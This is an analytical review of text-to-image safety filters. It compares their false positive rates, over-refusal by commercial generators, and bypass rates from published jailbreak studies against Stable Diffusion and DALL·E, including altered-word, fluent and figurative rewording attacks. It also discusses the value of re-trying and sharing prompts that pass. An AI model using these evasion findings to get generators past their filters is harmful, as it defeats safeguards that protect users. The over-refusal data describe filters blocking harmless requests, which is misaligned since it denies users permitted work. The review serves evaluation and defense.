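| Share of the 578 concepts kept | Accuracy on Qu and colleagues' prompts | Accuracy on Schramowski's prompts and harmless captions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% |
| 25% | 56.0% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 54.8% | 56.1% |

With half of the concept list removed, accuracy on the first dataset fell by 19 points. The Latent Guard paper takes this as proof that the filter uses its list and that a host can change what it blocks. The drop should have been smaller if each concept covered a wide range of related ideas, because the remaining half would have made up for much of what was missing. Latent Guard can recognise a synonym of a listed concept, but it still needs a long list. If a host leaves a subject off, the filter may have the same kind of gap that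 Stable Diffusion's checker has for violence.

At a fixed threshold, adding a concept can raise the false positive rate but never lower it, because each new entry gives harmless prompts another chance to match. A host can also add entries for reasons other than safety, as with the president's name, and Rando and colleagues warned that secret concept lists could be used for censorship.

Liu and colleagues directly compared Latent Guard, a concept filter, with a text classifier. They trained the classifier on the same prompts, with the same architecture and the same unchanged CLIP encoder, but it labelled each prompt safe or unsafe without using a list of concepts. The classifier's accuracy was 73.7% on Qu and colleagues' prompts and 65.4% on Schramowski's, and Latent Guard's was higher by 5.7 and 4.7 percentage points. This comparison is fairer than most because the training data and encoder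 were the same. But neither dataset consists of prompts written to get past a filter, so the results don't establish which design is harder to bypass.

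## What does "conservative" mean, and what does it cost?

A conservative filter is one that its developers have set or trained to block in doubtful cases. Some doubtful prompts are harmless, so such a filter has a higher false positive rate. Researchers need to test a filter on harmless prompts to tell whether it is conservative.

### Where the word comes from

In *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024) used "conservative" to describe the DistilBERT classifier. They tested their automated attack tool, JailFuzzer (first called Atlas), against several filters on Stable Diffusion. It got past the keyword list and the built-in checker every time, but past the classifier for only 82% to 90% of the prompts. The paper presents the classifier result as a success even against "more conservative text-classifier-based filters".

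Dong and colleagues measured the one-time and re-use bypass rates, the number of queries, and the similarity of the resulting images to reference images. They tested the classifier on 200 unsafe prompts and no harmless ones, so they could not measure its false positive rate. They apparently inferred that the classifier was conservative from its lower bypass rate, so it would be circular to then explain the lower rate by saying the classifier is conservative.

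A low bypass rate can have other causes. A disguised prompt counts as a bypass only if it passes the filter and the image still matches the original request closely enough. The rate can be low because the filter recognises unsafe meaning well, or because the prompts that pass no longer carry the original meaning. An image filter that the researchers trained to block dogs and cats also stopped about 5% of the attacks, and they didn't describe that filter as conservative.

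*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), a later attack study, reports that the same classifier had a false positive rate of 68.9% on harmless literary or indirect descriptions. The classifier let through 31.0% of the study's disguised prompts, while each of five other text filters let through at least 83.5%. The paper attributes this difference to the classifier's "aggressive detection threshold".

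The figure would be direct evidence of caution if it came from harmless prompts, but it may not have. It nearly matches the share of disguised prompts that the classifier blocked (69.0%), and the only prompts mentioned in the description of the experiments are a set of 200, mainly sexual. The researchers may have counted blocked attacks as false positives, although those attacks asked for explicit images. The figure is also more than four times the 15.6% that Kim and colleagues measured on harmless prompts. Their threshold of 0.5 isn't an aggressive setting.

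### Strictness is a setting

Caution and design are separate properties. A host can make a text classifier or a concept filter stricter without changing how it works.

For a text classifier, the simplest way is to lower the threshold. The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the probability that a prompt is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe:

log-odds = ln(P / (1 − P))

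For the DistilBERT classifier, the log-odds equal the difference between its two output scores. The earlier example prompt, with a probability of 0.82, has log-odds of 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 0, so a disguise has to lower the prompt's log-odds by 1.5 to get it through. A threshold of 0.2 corresponds to ln(0.2 / 0.8), or −1.4, so the disguise has to lower them by 2.9. The required change almost doubles, although the classifier itself stays the same. But the lower threshold also blocks every harmless prompt with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5.

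Even 2.9 isn't necessarily a wide margin. Kim and colleagues show that the classifier's probability for a harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard rose from 0.05 to 0.92 when a language model rewrote the prompt in African American Vernacular English. That is a change of 5.4 in log-odds, though both versions describe the same picture. The example is extreme, and the score moved up rather than down, but it shows how strongly wording alone can affect this classifier.

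Changing the threshold can turn a lenient filter into a very strict one. OpenAI's Moderation API rarely blocks harmless prompts at its normal threshold, but at the threshold needed to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, it would block almost half of the harmless ones.

With Latent Guard, a host gets the same effect by raising the distance threshold γ. If the nearest concept is 0.40 away, the prompt passes with γ at 0.35 but is blocked at 0.45. Stable Diffusion's checker measures similarity instead of distance, so the host has to lower its thresholds.

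The host can also add concepts. Suppose that each concept wrongly matches one harmless prompt in 10,000 and that these mistakes are independent. With n concepts, the false positive rate is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This gives 1.0% for 100 concepts, 5.6% for the 578 that Liu and colleagues used to train Latent Guard, and 9.5% for 1,000. Real lists contain near-synonyms that match the same prompts, so the rate would grow more slowly. Adding a concept makes the filter stricter about one subject, while changing the threshold affects every subject on the list.

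### How many blocks are right?

A filter with a false positive rate of only a few per cent can still be wrong in most of its blocks, because most prompts on an ordinary service are probably harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1% are unsafe, and its filter blocks 94% of the unsafe prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. The filter blocks 9,400 unsafe prompts and 49,500 harmless ones, so only about 16% of its blocks are correct.

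The 1% and the 5% are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on both. In general, with a share u of unsafe prompts, a block rate B and a false positive rate F, the share of right blocks is

uB / (uB + (1 − u)F)

If 10% of the prompts were unsafe, the same filter would correctly block 94,000 prompts and wrongly block 45,000, so 68% of its blocks would be correct. A host with many users who seek unsafe images can therefore justify a stricter filter than a host with few.

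The next table applies the formula to the rates Kim and colleagues measured on prompts in standard American English. It again assumes a million prompts, 1% of them unsafe.

| Filter | Risky prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier | 71.6% | 15.6% | 7,200 | 154,000 | 4% |
| Latent Guard | 37.3% | 3.8% | 3,700 | 37,500 | 9% |
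| OpenAI Moderation API | 30.0% | 0.2% | 3,000 | 2,100 | 59% |

The API's 59% is uncertain because it is based on five wrongly blocked prompts out of 2,400. Given sampling error, the true share could be from about 40% to 80%. Real users' harmless prompts may also be harder to tell from unsafe ones than these adapted photo captions are.

The strictest and most lenient filters in the table are both text classifiers, so being a text classifier doesn't make a filter conservative. Latent Guard, the only concept filter, falls between them.

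The DistilBERT classifier might still block more than Latent Guard because it is better at telling prompts apart. A standard way to separate skill from strictness is to assume that the scores of harmless and risky prompts form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations, is then

d = Φ⁻¹(B) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Moving the threshold changes B and F but leaves d the same. On Kim and colleagues' figures, d is 1.58 for the classifier and 1.45 for Latent Guard, which is a small difference. If a host raised Latent Guard's γ until it stopped 15.6% of the harmless prompts, it should catch about 67% of the risky ones, close to the classifier's 71.6%. Most of the gap between these two filters therefore looks like a difference in strictness.

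The bell curves are only an approximation, and the comparison may give a different result on other prompts. On Schramowski's real-user prompts, *Seeing It Before It Happens* reports an AUROC of 58.7% for the classifier, while Liu and colleagues report 74.9% for Latent Guard. Latent Guard was probably better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones there, although the two papers may have used different harmless captions.

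### Dialect and strictness

Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rewrite their prompts in five dialects. It refused to rewrite some of the risky ones, so the researchers kept only the prompts it had rewritten in all five. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then translated every prompt back into standard English, and the translations differed negligibly from the originals on three automatic scorers.

Each cell of the table gives the share of harmless prompts blocked, followed by the share of risky prompts blocked.

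| Variety of English | DistilBERT classifier | Latent Guard | OpenAI Moderation API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% / 71.6% | 3.8% / 37.3% | 0.2% / 30.0% |
| African American Vernacular | 32.4% / 88.1% | 8.1% / 52.4% | 0.1% / 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% / 76.1% | 2.8% / 45.2% | 0.2% / 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% / 74.1% | 8.6% / 41.9% | 0.3% / 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% / 69.4% | 1.3% / 34.6% | 0.2% / 29.8% |
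| Jamaican | 8.0% / 73.2% | 6.5% / 41.7% | 0.2% / 25.4% |

For African American Vernacular English, the classifier behaves as though its threshold were lower. It blocks more prompts, harmless and risky alike, and d hardly changes (1.64 instead of 1.58). For Chicano English, it blocks almost three times as many harmless prompts but only slightly more risky ones, and d falls to 0.87. The higher false positive rate for Chicano English arises mostly because the classifier is worse at telling harmless prompts from risky ones, so a high false positive rate alone doesn't prove that a filter is conservative.

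The Moderation API, by contrast, blocks fewer risky prompts in most of the dialects, with no clear change for harmless ones. In a smaller test with German, it also blocked fewer risky prompts in dialect, 24.1% in Bavarian compared with 31.9% in the standard language.

Typing errors hardly affected the classifier, but they raised Latent Guard's false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues added errors to the standard prompts until their CLIP embeddings had moved as far as the dialect moved them. Latent Guard works from CLIP's embedding, which may be why it reacts to misspelling. Much of its extra blocking of harmless dialect prompts could come from this general sensitivity.

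### Refusals by whole systems

Users of a commercial generator experience the combined effect of all its filters. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often five systems refuse harmless prompts that sound risky, which they call over-refusal. One such prompt asks for a tutorial on destroying structures with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

A language model wrote the prompts, mostly by adapting a set of harmless questions for chatbots. The full benchmark has 4,600 prompts in nine categories, and the main test used 200 from each category. A second set contains 1,785 openly harmful counterparts. The same language model screened the harmless prompts for safety. People then checked 100 prompts per category and confirmed more than 92% of the model's "harmless" labels.

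| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the concept checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| Black Forest Labs' FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL·E 3 on the ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% |

These refusal rates are higher than ordinary users would see. Cheng and colleagues wanted prompts near the boundary, so they kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. The rates also aren't comparable to Kim and colleagues' false positive rates, which come from plain captions.

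Cheng and colleagues suspect that the two versions of DALL·E 3 use the same filters, with a stricter setting on the website because it serves the general public. If so, that setting alone explains the gap between 18.5% and 51.7%, but the evidence the researchers cite doesn't include confirmation from OpenAI.

Stable Diffusion's concept checker looks extremely lenient, partly because it doesn't check for most of the nine categories. Even for sexual content, it stopped only 7.5% of the harmless prompts and 16.5% of the harmful ones. About 60% of the harmful sexual prompts still produced an image that a majority of three AI models judged harmful, so the checker is poor at detection as well as lenient. Other image filters can be strict. FLUX1.1 Pro, which also checks finished images, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence.

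An image filter can be right to refuse a harmless prompt. For 10.8% of the harmless prompts, Stable Diffusion made harmful images that the checker didn't block. Blocking them would have protected users from images they hadn't asked for, but the benchmark would have counted each block as over-refusal.

Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.898. There were exceptions. For example, in the illegal activities category, FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts but only 58.4% of the harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out disguised prompts, so the correlation doesn't show that systems with more false positives are harder to bypass.

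### Is the text classifier conservative?

The DistilBERT classifier appears stricter than Latent Guard and the Moderation API, at least on Kim and colleagues' prompts. It blocked about four times as many harmless prompts as Latent Guard but was only slightly better at telling harmless prompts from risky ones. Its threshold was an ordinary 0.5, so the strictness probably comes from its training on Reddit posts. Nothing suggests that its developer intended it to be this strict.

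Dong and colleagues instead compared the classifier with a keyword list, Stable Diffusion's checker and other image filters. Running all of them on the same harmless prompts would show whether the classifier is more conservative. The next step would be to adjust the filters to equal false positive rates and repeat the attacks. If the classifier's advantage disappeared, its caution would explain why it had been harder to bypass. Neither attack study compares filters in this way, so conservatism remains an untested explanation for the classifier's resistance.

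## Which filters held up in tests on Stable Diffusion?

The claim that the text classifier is harder to bypass comes mainly from two attack studies. Yang and colleagues released theirs in 2023, and Dong and colleagues followed in 2024 with nearly the same test, so the results are easy to compare. Both studies are now dated because stronger attacks and newer generators have appeared, and later results don't all support the claim.

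### How the tests worked

The researchers tested the filters on 200 unsafe prompts that Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write. They attached one filter at a time to Stable Diffusion and measured the share of these unaltered prompts it blocked. They then ran an automated closed-box attack that searched for a disguised version of each blocked prompt. Yang and colleagues' attack altered words, while Dong and colleagues' attack reworded prompts in fluent English.

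Each request to the generator counted as one query. Yang and colleagues allowed up to 60 queries per prompt. Dong and colleagues allowed a total of 54, in one round of 4 and five rounds of 10.

A disguised prompt that passed the filter counted as a success only if CLIP placed the new image close enough to the original unsafe prompt:

cos(image, original prompt) ≥ 0.26

This threshold is fairly demanding, since even a good caption usually scores only about 0.3 with its picture. In the later attack study that reported the doubtful 68.9% false positive rate, four people also judged 200 images. They rated 78 of the 89 images that scored above 0.26 as fully matching the original prompt and 3 as not matching it. But the score measures how well the image fits the whole description, not how explicit it is. A picture of clothed people in the right room might also reach 0.26, so the tests may count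 some harmless images as successes.

The one-time bypass rate is the share of attacked prompts for which the attack found a successful disguise:

one-time bypass rate = prompts successfully disguised / prompts attacked

Dong and colleagues' bypass rates seem to count only prompts that the filter blocked in their plain form. The text classifier blocked 188 of the 200 plain prompts (94%), and its lowest and highest bypass rates, 82.45% and 89.89%, match 155/188 and 169/188. The other 12 prompts passed the filter undisguised and aren't included in the rates.

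For the re-use bypass rate, the researchers took the disguised prompts that had succeeded once and ran them again with new random seeds:

re-use bypass rate = repeat uses that pass / all repeat uses

### The first results

The table leaves out a filter for dogs and cats, which both teams used to demonstrate their attacks without unsafe images. The ranges for Dong and colleagues cover two versions of their attack and, except for the built-in checker, three versions of Stable Diffusion.

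| Filter | Block rate | One-time bypass, Yang and colleagues | Re-use bypass, Yang and colleagues | One-time bypass, Dong and colleagues | Re-use bypass, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 100% | 82.45–89.89% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 63% | 100% | 69.35% | 100% | 50.45–51.64% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 71.52% | 100% | 51.74–60.97% |
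| CLIP-based image classifier | 82% | 100% | 69.71% | 100% | 51.49–69.23% |

Only the text classifier stopped any prompts throughout an entire attack. The keyword list blocked every prompt in its original form, but Yang and colleagues got altered versions of all of them past it, using an average of only 2.3 queries.

The classifier was harder to bypass than the other filters, but it still usually failed. In Yang and colleagues' test, it blocked about 20% of all 200 prompts from start to finish (0.94 × (1 − 0.7884)). In Dong and colleagues' test, it blocked between 19 and 33 of 200. The other four filters blocked none from start to finish.

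The ranking is less clear by number of queries. Yang and colleagues needed an average of 19.7 queries per prompt for the text classifier, compared with 9.5 for Stable Diffusion's checker, but they needed even more, 22.3, for the CLIP-based image classifier. Dong and colleagues needed 10.7 to 15.5 queries for the text classifier and no more than 8.4 for any other filter in the table.

The two attacks also affected the images differently. Both teams compared the images from disguised prompts with those Stable Diffusion made from the plain prompts without a filter, using the FID score, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. In Yang and colleagues' test, the score was 104 for the keyword list, 108 for the checker and 156 for the text classifier, so the images that got past the classifier matched the original request least closely. In Dong and colleagues' test on the same early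 version of Stable Diffusion, the classifier's scores were 105 and 106, lower than the checker's 114 and 116. Fluent rewording got past the classifier more often than altered words did, and with less loss of meaning.

Yang and colleagues also combined each filter with the one that blocks non-English words. This lowered the text classifier's one-time bypass rate from 78.84% to 73.61% and left the keyword list and the checker at 100%. The extra filter helped much more against some older attacks, reducing the bypass rate of one from 100% to 36% against Stable Diffusion's checker.

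### Using a prompt again

Once a prompt had passed a prompt-side filter, it passed every time. Image filters could still block it on a later attempt because each new seed produced a different picture. They stopped 28% to 31% of repeats in Yang and colleagues' test and 31% to 50% in Dong and colleagues' test.

This reverses the order of the text classifier and Stable Diffusion's checker. To use a disguised prompt twice, an attacker has to find it and then get it past the filter again, so the overall success rate is the product of the two rates. In Yang and colleagues' tests, that is 79% for the classifier (0.7884 × 1) and 69% for the checker (1 × 0.6935). In Dong and colleagues' tests on the same version of Stable Diffusion, it is 82% to 88% for the classifier and 50% to 52% for the checker. The keyword list stays at 100% in both studies.

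The checker did even better against older methods. Yang and colleagues tested three general-purpose text attacks, which got 94% to 100% of prompts past the checker once but had re-use rates of only 27% to 39%. Rando and colleagues' handwritten prompts passed in 33% of repeats, and Qu and colleagues' prompts passed in 41%.

An image filter's advantage shrinks if the user can simply try again. Suppose each repeat passes with probability r and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

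1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With r = 0.69, two attempts give a 90% chance of getting past the filter at least once, and with r = 0.50, three attempts give 87.5%. The real chances are probably lower, because the filter may block some prompts with almost every seed, which the averages don't show. A changing seed mostly means that misuse takes more attempts, which matters more on a service that charges for each image or suspends accounts after repeated blocks.

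Re-use matters because people can share prompts. A prompt that gets past a text classifier will work for anyone who copies it until the host changes the filter, but one that gets past an image filter once may still give the next person a black picture.

### Altered words

Later researchers have tested the same filters with other attacks. In 2025, Jin, Weng and colleagues compared prompt-side filters in *JailbreakDiffBench*. They presented no attack of their own, so they had less reason than other teams to make any filter look weak. They used 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 undisguised unsafe prompts and 2,000 disguised ones from two versions of an existing attack that alters words.

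The benchmark's text classifier is almost certainly the Reddit-trained one, which has the same name. The benchmark also includes a DistilBERT model from one of DiffGuard's developers, apparently the smallest version of DiffGuard. The block rates in the table combine Jin and colleagues' results for nine kinds of unsafe content.

| Filter | Harmless prompts blocked | Undisguised unsafe prompts blocked | Disguised prompts that passed |
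|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 1.6% | 17% | 86.4–86.8% |
| Text classifier | 14.6% | 77% | 1.9–6.3% |
| DiffGuard, smallest version | 2.2% | 46% | 1.8–4.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.1% | 30% | 29.3–30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 13.8% | 79% | 1.5–12.1% |

Here the text classifier let through at most 6.3% of the disguised prompts, compared with about 86% for the keyword list, a far wider gap than in the two earlier studies. But the classifier also blocked nine times as many harmless prompts as the list. DiffGuard did as well as the classifier on the disguised prompts while blocking only 2.2% of the harmless ones, so a filter can stop this attack without a high false positive rate.

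The disguised prompts were easy for both classifiers to catch. The Reddit-trained one caught 94% to 98% of them but only 77% of the undisguised unsafe prompts, and DiffGuard's catch rate was about 50 points higher on the disguised prompts than on the undisguised ones. The prompts were also fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues' test was harder because the attack could try again whenever the filter blocked it.

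The benchmark's keyword list can't have worked exactly like the one in the earlier studies, although Jin and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues for it. Of the benchmark's 521 sexual prompts, 183 came from Yang and colleagues' set, and the original list blocked every prompt in that set. The original list would therefore have blocked at least 35% of the sexual prompts, but the benchmark's list blocked 30.5%. The words or the matching rule must have been different, so results for "the keyword list" may not carry over from one paper to another.

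Jin and colleagues name Stable Diffusion's concept filter among the image filters they evaluated, but their main comparison has no result for it, so the benchmark doesn't settle how it compares with the text classifier.

Two other studies re-ran Yang and colleagues' attack and got very different bypass rates. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for a newer attack. In that test, the baseline got past the text classifier for 67% of prompts and the keyword list for 50%. The study with the doubtful false positive rate used the original 200 prompts with a different generator, and reported 14.5% for the classifier and 97% for the list.

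The classifier's rate for one attack thus ranges from 14.5% to 78.84%, and in one of the three tests the keyword list stopped more prompts than the classifier did. Different starting prompts explain part of this, because Zhang and colleagues took theirs from Schramowski's collection. But the tests that produced 14.5% and 78.84% used the same 200 prompts and the same classifier, so the prompts don't explain that gap. The teams may have used different settings or counted successes differently. Researchers also have little reason to tune an older attack carefully when they run it only to compare it with their own, so these re-runs are weaker evidence than they seem.

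### Fluent rewording

A prompt disguised by altering words often reads strangely, unlike one fluently reworded in ordinary English. Dong and colleagues measured the difference with perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. Their own disguised prompts averaged between 31 and 38, depending on the filter, and those from Yang and colleagues' attack averaged between 390 and 1,147. When they supplemented Stable Diffusion's checker with a filter that blocked prompts with unusually high perplexity, their attack still had a one-time bypass rate of 100%.

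Results for fluent prompts vary as widely as those for altered words. In the study with the doubtful false positive rate, 31% of its own fluent prompts got past the text classifier and 99% got past the keyword list. The study also re-ran Dong and colleagues' attack, which got past the classifier 11.5% of the time and the list 81% of the time. Dong and colleagues had reported at least 82% for the classifier and 100% for the list. The classifier was harder to bypass than the list in both sets of results, but its bypass rate was several times lower in the re-run.

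Zhang and colleagues found that the order is reversed for one kind of fluent rewording, figurative language. They tested their attack on an early version of Stable Diffusion with 400 prompts, 100 each for sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content, and compared it with six older attacks. The table gives the share of disguised prompts that passed each filter. GuardT2I is a research filter that translates a disguised prompt into plainer wording before checking it.

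| Filter | Three attacks with altered words | Three older attacks with fluent rewording | Figurative language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 32–50% | 21–47% | 84% |
| Text classifier | 5–67% | 8–33% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 78–91% | 92–98% | 100% |
| Latent Guard | 83–88% | 98–100% | 100% |
| GuardT2I | 18–68% | 18–79% | 91% |

The text classifier was clearly more resistant to the six older attacks than Stable Diffusion's checker. Its advantage over the keyword list was less consistent, as the list stopped more prompts for two of the six. Against figurative language, the classifier did only slightly better than the checker. The keyword list did slightly better than both, but still let through 84% of the prompts.

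These rates include prompts whose images may have been harmless, so Zhang and colleagues also used a language model that accepts images to judge the results. Of the figurative prompts, 75% passed the keyword list and produced an unsafe image. The share was 82% for both the text classifier and Stable Diffusion's checker, and 93% for Latent Guard.

The starting prompts add some uncertainty to these results. Jin and colleagues had people relabel Schramowski's whole collection, and the labelers judged 36.3% of the prompts safe or irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues selected prompts they considered sensitive, but some may still have been mild enough that a filter was right to let them pass.

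Combining filters didn't help much. When Zhang and colleagues used the text classifier together with the CLIP-based image classifier, 94% of the figurative prompts still passed, the same as with the text classifier alone. They then tried the successful prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 with the same two filters. The share that passed fell from 99% to 80% for sexual content, but only from 97% to 96% for violent content. The text classifier gets the same prompts whichever generator is used, so the drop must come from the image filter, which fits the earlier re-use results.

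According to Zhang and colleagues, even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading language models of 2025, couldn't reliably recognise the figurative prompts from the text. The researchers studied this only for sexual content.

Getting past a filter is often much easier than getting an unsafe image. Jin and colleagues tested five attacks on a system with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt-side filter and a separate image filter. They used 400 prompts and several generators. On the four versions of Stable Diffusion among them, the results were:

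| Class of attack | Prompts that passed both filters | Prompts that passed and gave an unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| Altered words (three attacks) | 0.5–8.0% | 0.5–8.0% |
| Fluent rewording (two attacks) | 49.8–57.0% | 3.5–8.3% |

About half of the fluent prompts passed, but at least 85% of those produced nothing that GPT-4o, the judging model, classified as harmful. Human reviewers reached similar figures. The two classes of attack were about equally successful in the end, although fluent rewording had a much higher bypass rate. This system contains neither the Reddit-trained classifier nor Stable Diffusion's checker, so the exact percentages don't apply to them. But any study that counts only whether a prompt passed makes fluent attacks look stronger than they are.

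Zhang and colleagues' figurative attack is an exception, because most of the prompts that passed did produce unsafe images. But they used a different standard and different filters from Jin and colleagues, so it's unclear how much of the contrast comes from the attack itself.

### Latent Guard and the text classifier

Stable Diffusion's checker examines images, so its results reflect both how it compares concepts and the later stage at which it checks. Latent Guard is a better comparison for the text classifier because both check prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the classifier outperforms Latent Guard against all six older attacks, usually by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues reported about 82% accuracy for Latent Guard on disguised prompts, but they used a different attack and prompts much like its training data.

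Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *MacPrompt*. They tested both filters against six older attacks and a new one that uses altered words. A language model wrote the starting prompts, and they reported results for sexual and violent content separately. The averages in the table weight all seven attacks equally.

| Prompts that passed | Latent Guard | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
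| Sexual content, new attack | 82% | 70% |
| Sexual content, average of seven attacks | 83% | 69% |
| Violent content, new attack | 80% | 98% |
| Violent content, average of seven attacks | 73% | 85% |

The text classifier was harder to bypass for sexual prompts and Latent Guard for violent ones, and this pattern doesn't depend on the new attack. Across the seven attacks, the classifier let fewer sexual prompts through in five and tied in another, while Latent Guard let fewer violent prompts through in six.

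The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. All of these bypass rates are even-numbered percentages, which suggests that Ye and colleagues used 50 prompts for each kind of content. In that case, the new attack's 12-point gap for sexual content amounts to six prompts and could be chance. The averages are more reliable, but less so than if they came from seven independent tests, because the attacks shared the same starting prompts. The rates also don't account for what the images showed.

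The classifier's weakness on violence is consistent with the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* results on undisguised prompts, where it missed far more bloody content than pornography. Which filter ranks higher therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Based on Ye and colleagues' averages, the classifier would lead by 14 points on sexual prompts alone, but the two filters would be within about a point of each other on an equal mix of sexual and violent prompts.

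This also matters for the older studies, because the 200 prompts that Yang's and Dong's teams used were mainly sexual, the kind of content the classifier handles best.

The mix of content can't fully explain the difference. Both recent studies tested the same three older attacks with fluent rewording. Zhang and colleagues found that 8% to 33% of these attacks' prompts got past the text classifier, averaged over four kinds of content. Ye and colleagues found 54% to 76% for sexual content and 94% for violent content. The results for Latent Guard were closer. Zhang and colleagues found 98% to 100%, while Ye and colleagues found 94% to 98% for sexual content and 66% to 92% for violent content. The text classifier's result probably depends more than Latent Guard's on the wording of the starting prompts, which came from real users in one study and from a language model in the other.

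## What protects DALL·E, and does it fit the pattern?

The researchers who tested Stable Diffusion chose each filter themselves and could run it alone. DALL·E was a hosted service, so OpenAI chose the filters and ran several at once. It published only part of their design, so outsiders have to rely on the company's documents and on closed-box tests.

### DALL·E 2

OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2 in April 2022. Its content policy banned violent, adult and political images, among others. According to OpenAI's product page, the service would not generate an image if its filters flagged a prompt or uploaded picture as a possible violation. The company also monitored use with software and human reviewers. A month into the preview, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) mentioned improvements to the text filters.

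OpenAI didn't say what kind of text filters these were. Yang and colleagues list hate, harassment, sexual content and self-harm among 11 categories that DALL·E 2 filtered. OpenAI's Moderation API uses the same category names, so it may have been one of the filters, but OpenAI could also have used a keyword list sorted into those categories.

OpenAI also removed explicit pictures from the training data. This affects bypass tests even though it isn't a safety filter, because a model trained on few explicit pictures may be unable to generate one even when every filter allows the prompt.

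### The layers around DALL·E 3

DALL·E 3 followed in 2023 as part of ChatGPT, where the language model GPT-4 turned the user's request into an image prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes five safeguards around the image generator.

| Layer | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by ChatGPT | The chat model declines to write a prompt | Language model as judge |
| Prompt classifiers | The Moderation API and similar models flag messages that may break the rules | Text classifier |
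| Blocklists | The system looks for listed terms, such as names of public figures | Keyword list |
| Prompt rewriting | ChatGPT removes public figures' names and describes branded objects in general terms | Not a filter, because it changes the request |
| Image classifiers | Trained models check the finished picture and may block it | Image filter |

None of the five is clearly a concept filter. The closest is the classifier for sexual images, which uses CLIP's image encoder, as Stable Diffusion's checker does. The checker compares the embedding with banned concepts, but OpenAI added a small model, trained on labelled pictures, that turns the embedding into a safety score. OpenAI doesn't describe the design of its separate classifier for detecting public figures, which could in principle compare each picture with stored examples. The company also doesn't name the other prompt classifiers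 or give any thresholds.

The system card does explain how OpenAI improved the classifier for sexual images. For the first version, a text moderation service rated the prompts, and each picture got its prompt's label. Many labels were wrong because prompts rated unsafe often produced safe pictures. OpenAI corrected them with an image-rating service from Microsoft, after people checked 1,024 pictures to find a suitable cut-off.

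The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was explicit. OpenAI therefore made training examples by pasting sexual images over a fifth of the area of harmless pictures. It also pasted harmless patches into copies of the same pictures so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. In use, the classifier scored three sections of each picture and took the highest score. Rando and colleagues had found a similar weakness in Stable Diffusion's checker.

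| Measure | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images caught, general test set | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Harmless images blocked, general test set | 22.3% | 10.4% |
| Sexual images caught, early users' pictures | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Sexual images caught, 64 hard cases | 1.6% | 78.1% |

On the general test set, the false positive rate fell by more than half while the classifier caught almost as many sexual images as before. On early users' pictures and the hard cases, it caught many more. OpenAI achieved this mainly through better training data, so a filter can become harder to get past without becoming more conservative. The false positive rate is the same with and without the three sections, perhaps because the general test set contained only square pictures, so the extra sections may cause more false positives on wide or tall pictures.

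OpenAI broke its results down by component only for requests for pictures of public figures. It ran 500 prompts from an early trial that were especially likely to produce such pictures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts and the image component refused 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the other 36.5% produced pictures without one. If the image component received only the prompts that ChatGPT had accepted, it refused about 44% of them (29.0 / 66.2). The breakdown doesn't isolate every layer, because the image component's refusals may come from more than one filter and prompt rewriting probably explains many of the pictures without a public figure.

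OpenAI also found that testers could get unsafe images from early versions of DALL·E 3 by describing them in harmless words. The company called this a weakness of input classifiers and gave it as a reason for using several layers. Zhang and colleagues' later results with figurative language support that view.

### Attacks on DALL·E

Yang and colleagues tested DALL·E 2 with the same 200 unsafe prompts they used on Stable Diffusion. DALL·E 2 blocked all 200 when they were unmodified. Six earlier attack methods had one-time bypass rates of 0% to 1%, while the team's own automated attack, SneakyPrompt, reached 57.15%. That figure is probably an average over several runs, since it isn't a whole number of prompts out of 200. The team reported the weakness to OpenAI but received no response.

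Dong and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 with 100 prompts and reported one-time bypass rates of 79.50% to 81.93% for JailFuzzer. Another attack study, from 2025, reported 84%. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the later figure isn't clearly higher.

Dong and colleagues also tried to stop the service from rewriting their prompts. Rewriting was one of OpenAI's five safeguards, so their success rates may overstate how often an ordinary user's disguised prompt would have worked.

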